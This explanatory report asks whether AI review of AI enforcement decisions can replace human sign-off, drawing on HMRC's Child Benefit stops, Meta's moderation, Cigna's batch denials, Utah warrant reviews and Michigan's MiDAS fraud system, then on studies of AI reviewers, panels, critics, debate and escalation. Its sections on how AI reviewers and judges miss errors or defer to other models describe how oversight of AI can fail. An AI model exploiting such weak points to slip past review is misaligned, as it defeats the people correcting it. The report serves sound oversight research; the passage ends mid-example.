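# Can AI review of AI enforcement decisions replace human sign-off?

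## What is an enforcement decision, and what is human sign-off for?

An enforcement decision is a decision that a person or organisation broke a rule, together with the sanction that follows. A tax office makes one when it fines a late filer, and a social media company makes one when it bans an account. Software has helped with this work for years, mostly by pointing officials towards possible violators. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) gives two American examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency is experimenting with automating how it chooses facilities to inspect. Other systems also decide that a rule was broken and propose or impose the sanction. This report calls such a system the deciding AI.

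The usual safeguard against a deciding AI's mistakes is human sign-off, in which a named or identifiable person approves each individual decision before it takes effect or becomes final. But the AI can make more decisions than the available staff can read, so one option is to have AI check them too. An AI reviewer is a separate model, or a separate run of the same model, that checks a decision and can confirm it, reverse it or escalate it to a person. Whether an AI reviewer can replace human sign-off depends on the purpose the sign-off was meant to serve.

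### From detection to appeal

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, runs Child Benefit, a payment to families. Claimants can lose it if they spend more than eight weeks abroad, or twelve in exceptional circumstances. In August 2025 HMRC began a national search for claimants who had left the country. It used data matching, which is much simpler than a modern AI model, but each case went through the same stages as it would if an AI were making the decision.

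IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires* reports that HMRC began with detection, comparing the records of more than six million families with government travel data. It picked out those who seemed to have stayed away too long. The finding that a family had emigrated rested on this match, which was poor evidence. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes unused airline bookings, including those of a family who never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate but were still recorded as leaving.

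According to the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC normally identifies a case and makes enquiries before it suspends a payment or ends eligibility (*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). This time HMRC stopped the money before it contacted the family. Parents then faced a form of about 70 questions, which was in effect the appeal for those HMRC had wrongly accused. By The Detail's count, HMRC stopped payments to about 23,800 families. About 9,600 were ineligible and 500 cases remain open. The other 13,700, nearly three in five, suffered a wrongful sanction, meaning a sanction on someone who did not break the rule.

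HMRC could have placed a second check at several points in this process. In its 2024 pilot, it placed one just after detection. It looked the claimant up in Pay As You Earn, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, because somebody with a current British payslip has probably not emigrated. HMRC dropped that check for the national rollout, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* attributes many more eligible families losing payments to the omission. According to the National Audit Office's analysis, HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Either a clerk or an AI reviewer could make such a check.

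Sign-off usually comes one step later, between the finding and the sanction. HMRC instead now gives families a month to reply before any suspension, as The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports. Only the family knew about the seizure at the gate, which neither a clerk nor an AI reviewer would have found in the travel file. The last place for a check is the appeal, where AI is already in use. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users can often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI.

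Systems can also let a real breach pass, which is called a missed violation. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of both platforms, considered a permanent Instagram ban. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. The first escalation led Meta to remove a different, abusive post. Only after a second did Meta identify the threats and ban the account. No sign-off rule would have helped the journalist, because sign-off begins only after a person or an automated system has proposed a sanction.

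### Why the cases outnumber the staff

Kazia Nowacki writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* that agencies have long had to police more firms and products without a proportionate increase in resources, and that AI tools raise their enforcement capacity, usually without costing proportionately more. AI saves money mostly in detection. HMRC could match six million families about as easily as six thousand, but someone still had to deal with every match.

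There will probably be more conduct to police, too. An AI agent that lists goods, posts messages or files forms for its owner can work all night, so working hours don't limit how many rules a firm run largely by such agents can break in a day. Complaints also become easier to file. A language model can draft an appeal in seconds that once took an angry user an evening, and it can as easily draft a hundred reports against somebody else's account. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman warned in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the European Union's new complaint rules might increase coordinated flagging. Nobody knows how large these effects will be, but they all add to the number of decisions to be made.

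For a sense of scale there is an old figure from Meta. Soon after October 2021 the company told its board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. Even at 99% accuracy, the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* points out, that would mean a million mistakes a day. Suppose that a person spent 30 seconds on each case. The total comes to 3 billion seconds, or about 833,000 hours, which would fill some 104,000 eight-hour shifts, and the same again the next day. Griffin and Stallman, on Verfassungsblog, put Facebook's moderators at 15,000 worldwide. If every one of them worked a full shift on the same day, each case would get a little over four seconds. (Meta has since shifted much of the work to AI that it credits with 13% fewer mistakes than people make, while staff call the result a mess, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in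 *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports.)

Reviewing only contested decisions would reduce the number of cases, but each one deserves more time. If users contested one decision in a hundred and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would still fill about 20,800 shifts a day.

Some kinds of sanction are less numerous, though. Reviewing all 23,800 benefit stops at the same ten minutes each would have taken roughly 500 shifts, or eight people for three months. Ten minutes may be too little to settle whether a family has emigrated, but even an hour each would have needed only about fifty people over the same period. The argument from volume is overwhelming for posts and comments but rather weak for benefit stops. Account bans fall somewhere between. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta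 disables billions of accounts a year. For every billion accounts disabled per year, spending thirty seconds on each would take about 2,900 shifts a day, which a large company could staff, while spending ten minutes on each would take about 57,000.

### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who insist on human involvement rarely specify what role they want the human to play. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles. Griffin and Stallman discuss six of them in the context of content moderation, and those six cover most of what people expect from human sign-off on an enforcement decision.

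Most people think first of the corrective role, in which a person catches mistakes. Some are errors of fact, like the unused airline ticket. In other cases the facts are right but the result is wrong, as for a family that stayed abroad for ten weeks because a child was in hospital there. A person may also notice that the system keeps flagging the same sort of people. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan as a warning. The unemployment agency's MiDAS system accused people of fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest, so review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still far too high.

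A person can also serve a justificatory role by giving reasons for a decision. A banned user wants to know which post broke which rule, if only to decide whether to contest the ban. The Instagram case drew more than 750 public comments, and many people who wrote to the Oversight Board complained that they had never received an explanation. In the closely related interface role, a person links the system to the people it affects. A helpline caseworker does this when she tells a parent what the travel match showed and types the parent's evidence into the file.

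The dignitary role is harder to define. McConnell, who sits on the Oversight Board, hears from banned users "desperate to find a human being who will take onboard their predicament". In the strong version of the argument, respect for a person accused of fraud requires that another human judge the accusation, whatever the outcome. In the weaker version, the person needs a chance to add context and contest the decision, which a human reviewer happens to provide. AI review might satisfy the weaker version but can never satisfy the strong one. Griffin and Stallman dismiss dignity as a reason for human review of posts. They doubt that a quick glance from a badly paid worker on the other side of the world does anything for it.

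Sign-off also provides accountability, because an auditor or a court can question the official who signed a benefit stop. She may also be a convenient person to blame, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who takes the blame when a system she could not control goes wrong. They call the sixth role "warm body", meaning that the person is there to keep a job, as when a union bargains for fraud officers to stay on the approval step. Griffin and Stallman think this is a very bad reason to keep people in content moderation, given what the work is like.

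The longer list adds people who take over or halt a system when it breaks down, people whose presence serves as proof that something has been done, and people who slow things down. This last role, friction, is probably more valuable in enforcement than is usually recognized. If staff must sign every suspension, an office can't easily suspend 23,000 families in three months without noticing.

The roles require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives honest reasons must be able to see how the system reached the result but doesn't need the power to overrule it, and a person who takes the blame only has to be present.

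### A gate or a switch

Sign-off also differs from other kinds of human involvement in its causal role. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and corrective if the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory signature is a gate, however routine it has become, while a period in which an official may veto a sanction is a switch. If the official is off sick, the sanction waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

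Meta has used both automatic enforcement and human sign-off. Under the cross-check programme that the Oversight Board examined, a post flagged by the company's systems stayed up until a human reviewed it if its author was on a special list. For most other users, the post came down at once. Human review protected the listed users from wrongful removals, but decisions took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules stayed visible in the meantime. Meta also uses both methods for bans. An account with enough strikes reaches an automatic threshold, but in the case of the threatened journalist, Meta's internal experts made the decision before the account reached it.

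A gate, where a person must approve each decision, is not necessarily better protection than a switch, where a person can step in to stop one. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is a necessary part of the decision but oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person with a switch may do more good. Karanicolas likewise finds it unsatisfactory simply to insert a human, since human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Review is nominal when a person is formally present but lacks the time, the information or the power to change the result. The weakness of a switch is timing, since an official who watches cases as they come in can stop a particular suspension, but one who reads the logs every Friday can only improve the following week's decisions.

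An AI reviewer can either approve enforcement decisions before they take effect or monitor the system and stop it if needed. Replacing human sign-off with AI review means that software approves the decisions, while people, if they stay involved at all, monitor the system and can stop it. Some legal duties of human review may rule out this design, but it is coherent.

Whether AI review is a good design has to be judged separately for each function of human sign-off. AI review replaces sign-off only for the functions it performs at least as well as the people who now sign do at their actual pace. For example, an AI reviewer might catch more unused airline tickets than a hurried clerk but leave the auditor with nobody to question.

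The answer may also change with the sanction. When a platform hides a comment, accuracy is nearly all that matters. Griffin and Stallman want users who are about to lose a whole account to be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them, with narrow exceptions such as spam. A family whose benefit stops has at least as good a claim to a human representative. However accurate AI review becomes, it cannot provide the human judgement that the strong dignitary argument requires or keep a fraud officer in work, so anyone who puts great weight on either function has a reason to keep human sign-off.

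## How well does human sign-off work when there are too many cases?

Human sign-off corrects mistakes only if the signer is able and willing to disagree with the system. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who supervise machines, and most of their findings are discouraging. So are records of how long real signers take. Human reviewers have also found thousands of errors, but under conditions that few sign-off schemes provide.

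### Why people agree with the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can build up slowly in a conscientious person. A benefits clerk might, for example, have to decide whether to approve each suspension that a fairly accurate system proposes. In her first week, she spends several minutes on each file and nearly always finds that the system was right. She begins to skim, and later she opens only the files that look odd. After a few months, she believes a suspension is justified mainly because the system proposed it. She approves the wrong suspensions too, because they look like all the others in her queue.

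Anchoring affects even clerks who do check, because people who have seen a proposed answer tend to start from it and adjust too little. If a clerk first reads that a family has probably emigrated, she may take a missing return flight as proof that they stayed away, whereas a colleague who saw the travel record first might suspect a gap in the data. She also starts looking for evidence that would overturn the finding, when she should be asking whether any evidence establishes it. When the file has too little evidence to do either, the sanction stands and the family has to prove its innocence, although nobody decided that it should.

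Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined whether government rules account for any of this. He collected 41 documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms: laws and bills, official guidance, and papers on some controversial American risk-scoring tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green then compared what each approach expects of people with research on how people behave.

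The restrictions on "solely" automated decisions fared worst because, read literally, such a law doesn't apply if a human has even token involvement (though some courts now examine whether the person who signed had a real role in the decision). Discretion did little better, because people make mistakes both when they accept a system's output and when they overrule it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

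Green also found little support for the usual ways of making review meaningful. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. He attributes the difficulty to the job itself. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than the work they did before.

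Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably do this job is persuasive for the cases he relies on most, but many of those are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year, which a reviewer cannot look up. An enforcement decision concerns something that has already happened, and a document may settle it, as a current payslip may settle whether a claimant has emigrated. Green's pessimism should apply less to factual checks like this, if the reviewer has time to make them.

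### How long a signature takes

ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal records, that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software found mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the treatments on an approved list, and a company doctor then had to approve the refusal, as many states require. The procedure resembles sign-off on a sanction, although refusing to pay for a treatment isn't a punishment for breaking a rule.

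One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At the average pace of about 1.2 seconds per claim, signing them would take about 40 hours. Even if she had done nothing else at work, she would have had only nine or ten seconds for each claim. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the speed, because there was nothing for her to read. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one remembered doing fifty in ten seconds. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment.

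Slow review had also protected patients indirectly. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it easier to pay small claims. Once a denial took only a second, Cigna no longer had that reason to pay. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and it added the test. This protection is the friction role of sign-off, and an organisation can lose it even when a doctor still signs every decision.

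Judges also hurry when they review search warrants, although no AI is involved. In the United States, police who want to search a home must generally persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. In Utah they apply electronically, and the system logs when the judge opens the application and when they decide. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end.

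A high approval rate proves little by itself, since police may mostly submit good applications, and the researchers admit that they have no standard for how many should fail. More troubling, they compared review times with document lengths and concluded that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. Some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district. During what judges call "Signing Week", the judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night.

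Utah's judiciary rejects the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio that the underlying data contained inaccuracies and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). Part of the gap may exist because the three-minute figure is a median, and a few very long reviews can pull an average far above the median. Utah Public Radio reported an average of about eight minutes for an earlier set of nearly 9,400 Utah warrants, although judges had approved nearly 60% of them in under three. Both sides could therefore be roughly right, and the typical warrant would still get very little attention.

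Judges also reviewed warrants quickly before the electronic system existed. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Besides having little time, judges usually see only what the officer has written. According to press reports, the judge who approved the raid in which Louisville police killed Breonna Taylor signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Investigators later found that the police had lied in the application, and a slower reading might not have exposed the lie.

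### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Neither Cigna's records nor Utah's show how many decisions were wrong. Michigan reviewed its own decisions, so its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, is the most useful case available. After the 2008 financial crisis, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, as Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency hired contractors to build MiDAS and let the system issue fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015.

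In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, counted as having committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the error was innocent, because the software could not judge intent.

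MiDAS then issued a demand for the money plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the seizures began. Many people found out only after the appeal deadline had passed.

Some of the evidence was also bad. When an employer reported wages by the quarter, the agency spread them evenly over every week of that quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in January and February, lost her job on the first of March and claimed benefits. The agency would calculate that she was earning $500 a week throughout March and conclude that she was hiding it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data.

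Staff took part in many of the cases, but they had little to decide. Examiners used the same decision trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant had not replied. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, says she never saw the questionnaire that MiDAS posted to her online account after an examiner opened a case against her. A year later the agency ordered her to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. The agency's own witness testified that an examiner had taken the steps that led to the order.

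The incentives also favored finding fraud. A consulting firm advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. The firm wanted examiners to review the system's recommendations, but proposed that they need a manager's approval only to disagree. Penalties also brought in money. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, as MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports.

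The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. Of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, it reversed 44%. (The figure of 93% that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from an earlier stage of the review and covers about 22,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

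Even if the cases that reached an investigator were no stronger than the rest, an official's judgement may not explain the gap. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-assisted cases as ones that also included contact with the claimant. Asking the accused person for an explanation may have improved the results more than an official's second look at the file did, and an AI reviewer could in principle ask too.

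The two groups are also hard to separate. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the log marked them as automatic, and the system had completed its steps within seconds of each other, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. If the agency could not tell afterwards whether a person had made a decision, some cases may be counted in the wrong group.

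A reversal does not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The penalty depended on intent, so these sanctions were still wrongful. Some other reversals mean only that the agency could no longer prove its case, because the employer never supplied weekly wages. The review also left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled.

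Even with those reservations, 44% means that some 9,900 findings were reversed on review despite staff involvement in the original decisions. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals made by about halfway through the review of staff-assisted cases. Wage averaging, which the federal Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. An examiner who followed the agency's policy perfectly would have approved the fraud findings based on wage averaging, so more careful sign-off under the same policy would not have prevented them.

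The damage continued long after the system ended. People lost homes and went bankrupt, Carr writes, and in January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. Four people who had sued in federal court did worse, because Chief Judge Sutton (2023) held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that they had not shown that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law. Michigan's legislature responded by requiring human verification of every fraud finding. That requirement rules out the arrangement with the 85% reversal rate but does not, on its own, rule out the one with the 44% rate.

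### When reviewers do catch errors

Michigan's review is also strong evidence that people can find mistakes. Agency staff went back over 62,784 cases and overturned 43,928, by MIRS's count. The agency and the accusations were the same, but staff no longer had to treat averaged wages as proof, and they could contact claimants and employers. Their superiors, under pressure from the courts and a member of Congress, now wanted them to find errors.

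*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, self-control, which an exhausted person lacks, and a desire to do the job properly. Michigan's examiners couldn't change the outcome because the decision trees dictated the answer. Cigna's doctors didn't know enough to spot errors, and their scorecards gave them a reason not to find out more. A Utah judge can refuse any warrant but may be tired, and hears from only one side.

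Three doctors ruled on one of the claims that Cigna denied. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor refused payment for the test in a batch of claims. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency that the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor then read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had looked at the case individually and still got it wrong, so time alone was not enough. It probably helped that the third doctor did not work for Cigna.

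Appeals to better-placed reviewers can therefore help a lot, but few people use them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest these denials. ProPublica reported that in Cigna's separate Medicare Advantage business, patients who were denied approval before treatment appealed about one denial in five and won about 80% of those appeals. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the other denials were probably sounder than that figure suggests, though some were surely wrong too.

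Green reports an exception to his findings. Staff who screen calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computer-generated risk score for each family. One evaluation found that they overrode many of the erroneous scores, even though the county asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Screeners could probably do this because they also knew what the caller had alleged. Making overrides somewhat harder may therefore be tolerable when reviewers have their own information about the case.

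Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This addresses anchoring, because the clerk reads the travel record and writes down what she thinks happened before she learns what the system concluded. But it also removes most of the time saved, because she has to decide every case herself.

Reviewers with limited time may do better to check selected cases than to read everything. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrated on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues recorded how the experts felt about the task but did not measure how many errors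 they caught, so the results are only a hint about good design.

Even a well-placed reviewer may make decisions worse if the system is better than she is. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so on questions that the case file can answer, the AI is now probably more accurate than the reviewer more often than not. Where it is, a person with a veto may block more correct decisions than wrong ones. People are still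 more accurate when they can learn something that the system cannot, as when a parent explains on the phone why the family never boarded the plane.

Clyde argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021) that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision as if it were their own would not need the automation, because those people could decide the cases themselves. This goes too far, since looking up a payslip takes much less work than finding a suspicious family among six million. But most organisations do not budget for enough staff to review every case that carefully. Cigna could have hired more doctors and shown them the files, but the man who designed its system told ProPublica that this would have been inefficient.

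How good an AI reviewer looks could therefore depend on the human review it replaces. Almost any system that read the file would do better than a doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds, but it is much harder to do better than an investigator who telephones the claimant, can reject the agency's calculations and faces no penalty for disagreeing. An agency that would never pay for such investigators can't fairly hold AI review to their standard, but it also shouldn't claim to have met that standard because its AI reviewer outperformed the hurried clerks it actually employed.

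## How is AI review built, and can it find another AI's mistakes?

An AI reviewer receives a case file, the rule allegedly broken, and the sanction the deciding AI proposes, then returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Unlike Cigna's doctors, it can read every page of every file, and it doesn't get tired. Whether it notices errors in the file depends a good deal on how the office sets up the review.

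### Reading the file again

The cheapest design is a second pass, in which the office sends the case back to the same model and asks it to look for mistakes. This adds one model call (a single request to a model) per case. The model can review the case in the conversation where it made the decision or in a new session without its earlier work. The office can instead send the case to a different model, preferably from another developer. That also adds one call per case, but the office then has to pay for, test and update two systems.

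*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Song scored 900 reviews under ten set-ups using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. Claude scored 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6 in a fresh session, while GPT-5.4, from another developer, scored 32.3. Neither the original-conversation score nor GPT-5.4's differed significantly from the fresh session's. A repeated review in the original conversation did significantly worse, at 21.7. A small, cheap model from a third developer scored only 24.0, so an office that buys the cheapest outside model to make its review "independent" may gain very little.

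Two reviews found more errors than one review did. A fresh session of Claude and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7%. Part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. The numbers are also rough, because a program matched complaints to planted errors and counted complaints about real but unplanted defects as false alarms. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

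Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Many enforcement errors are not contradictions. For example, nothing in a Michigan fraud file conflicted with the averaged wages, because the averaging was the agency's own method.

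Reviewers can also reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of computer chip designs and found that they did this routinely, though they rarely missed a bug. An enforcement reviewer that did the same would drop many justified sanctions. Using a different model as the reviewer seems to help only modestly. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested AI checks on image labels, and on a set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o challenged 2,805 correct labels when it checked its own work, while the best outside model challenged 2,692. In the chip study, the largest improvement came from asking the reviewer for its reasoning before its verdict.

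Song's reviewers missed most errors and the chip reviewers missed few, so an office can't rely on an error rate from another field. It has to measure both kinds of error on its own cases, using files where someone has established the truth.

### Panels, critics and debates

A panel puts the same case to several models, or to several runs of one model, and takes the majority verdict. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But AI judges' mistakes are far from independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated another judging model's confident errors about 96% of the time.

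In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven judges. No voting or discussion scheme significantly improved the accuracy of the AI panels at any panel size. Discussion could even do harm, because in panels without a mix of judges, those in a correct minority switched sides more often than those in an incorrect minority. In mixed panels, the opposite happened. An office that wants a panel should therefore use different models, and should probably collect their votes before they see each other's arguments.

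Another design adds a critic, a model that receives the proposed sanction and must make the best case against it. A judge model then reads the file, the sanction and the objection before deciding. This takes two model calls. The design includes a critic because a judge that sees only the argument for a sanction tends to accept it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how much a critic helps a judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when the proposer argued unopposed. The critic made no difference in the other two.

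In the successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting right answers about as often as before. If this carried over to enforcement, a critic would help judges catch more wrongful sanctions without leading them to reject many more justified ones. Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the objection for itself. In the two failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own after seeing the critic's objection, and treated the objection itself as evidence. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a single objection captures most of the gain and costs less to run.

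The experiment covered only five pairings, and it is harder to verify whether a family has emigrated than whether a program runs. The critics were also free to agree. A critic told to object will object to sound sanctions too, so the judge must be able to recognize a weak objection. Telling critics to object also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the flaw. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL. One practical test showed that the hole did not exist. In a benefits case, the equivalent test might be a phone call to the parent.

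In a full debate, one model argues for the sanction, another argues against it, and a judge decides after several rounds. If each side gets three turns, the debate takes seven model calls, including the verdict. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems smarter than they are. By 2024, Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit when the judge could see everything. Enforcement review usually resembles the second situation, because the judge and both debaters work from the same file. If only the family knows the decisive fact, neither the debaters nor the judge will have it.

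Carro and colleagues tested debate with human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. (They started below 50% because the design ensured that about half of them held a wrong belief about the topic.) Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help them. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor for someone who can stop a family's income, but debate looks more useful for preparing a case for a human appeals officer than for an AI reviewer.

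The order of the arguments can also affect the verdict. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), better AI judges are less likely to change their verdict when the two answers are swapped, but even they sometimes do. An office can run the judge once in each order and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the case is close.

### Which cases go to a person

The remaining design combines AI review with human judgement. The AI reviewer decides a case unless its confidence falls below a set level or two reviewers disagree, in which case it escalates the case to a person. This requires extra staff time rather than extra computing. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes adding a separate model that learns to estimate, from the moderating model's output, how likely that model is to be wrong. The system then escalates a post if the expected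 cost of a mistake justifies paying for human review.

An AI reviewer's confidence is a weak guide to which cases need a person when a mistake looks like a routine case. A reviewer that accepted Michigan's averaged wages could have rated a false fraud finding with high confidence, and a rule that escalates only low-confidence cases would not have sent it to anyone. Escalating by type of case avoids this problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a division of work in which people keep the hard cases, such as those with ambiguous intent or unfamiliar cultural context, and the AI supplies reasons to help them. Under that rule, every accusation of fraud would reach a person, since fraud depends on intent.

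The reviewer may also need a way to report that the file doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a system for sellers on an e-commerce site who appeal against a penalty. After a first reviewer rejects the appeal, the system must approve it, reject it or request more information. That last option would have suited many of the families who lost Child Benefit, because a reviewer could have asked for a payslip or proof that they never boarded. However, the system learns from the decisions of past second-level reviewers and treats them as correct, so it will also learn any bad habit those reviewers shared.

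### A million proposed sanctions

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000,000 sanctions, of which 50,000 (5%) are wrongful and 950,000 are justified. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of the wrongful sanctions and mistakenly reverses 2% of the justified ones would correct 40,000 wrongful sanctions, miss 10,000 and reverse 19,000 justified ones.

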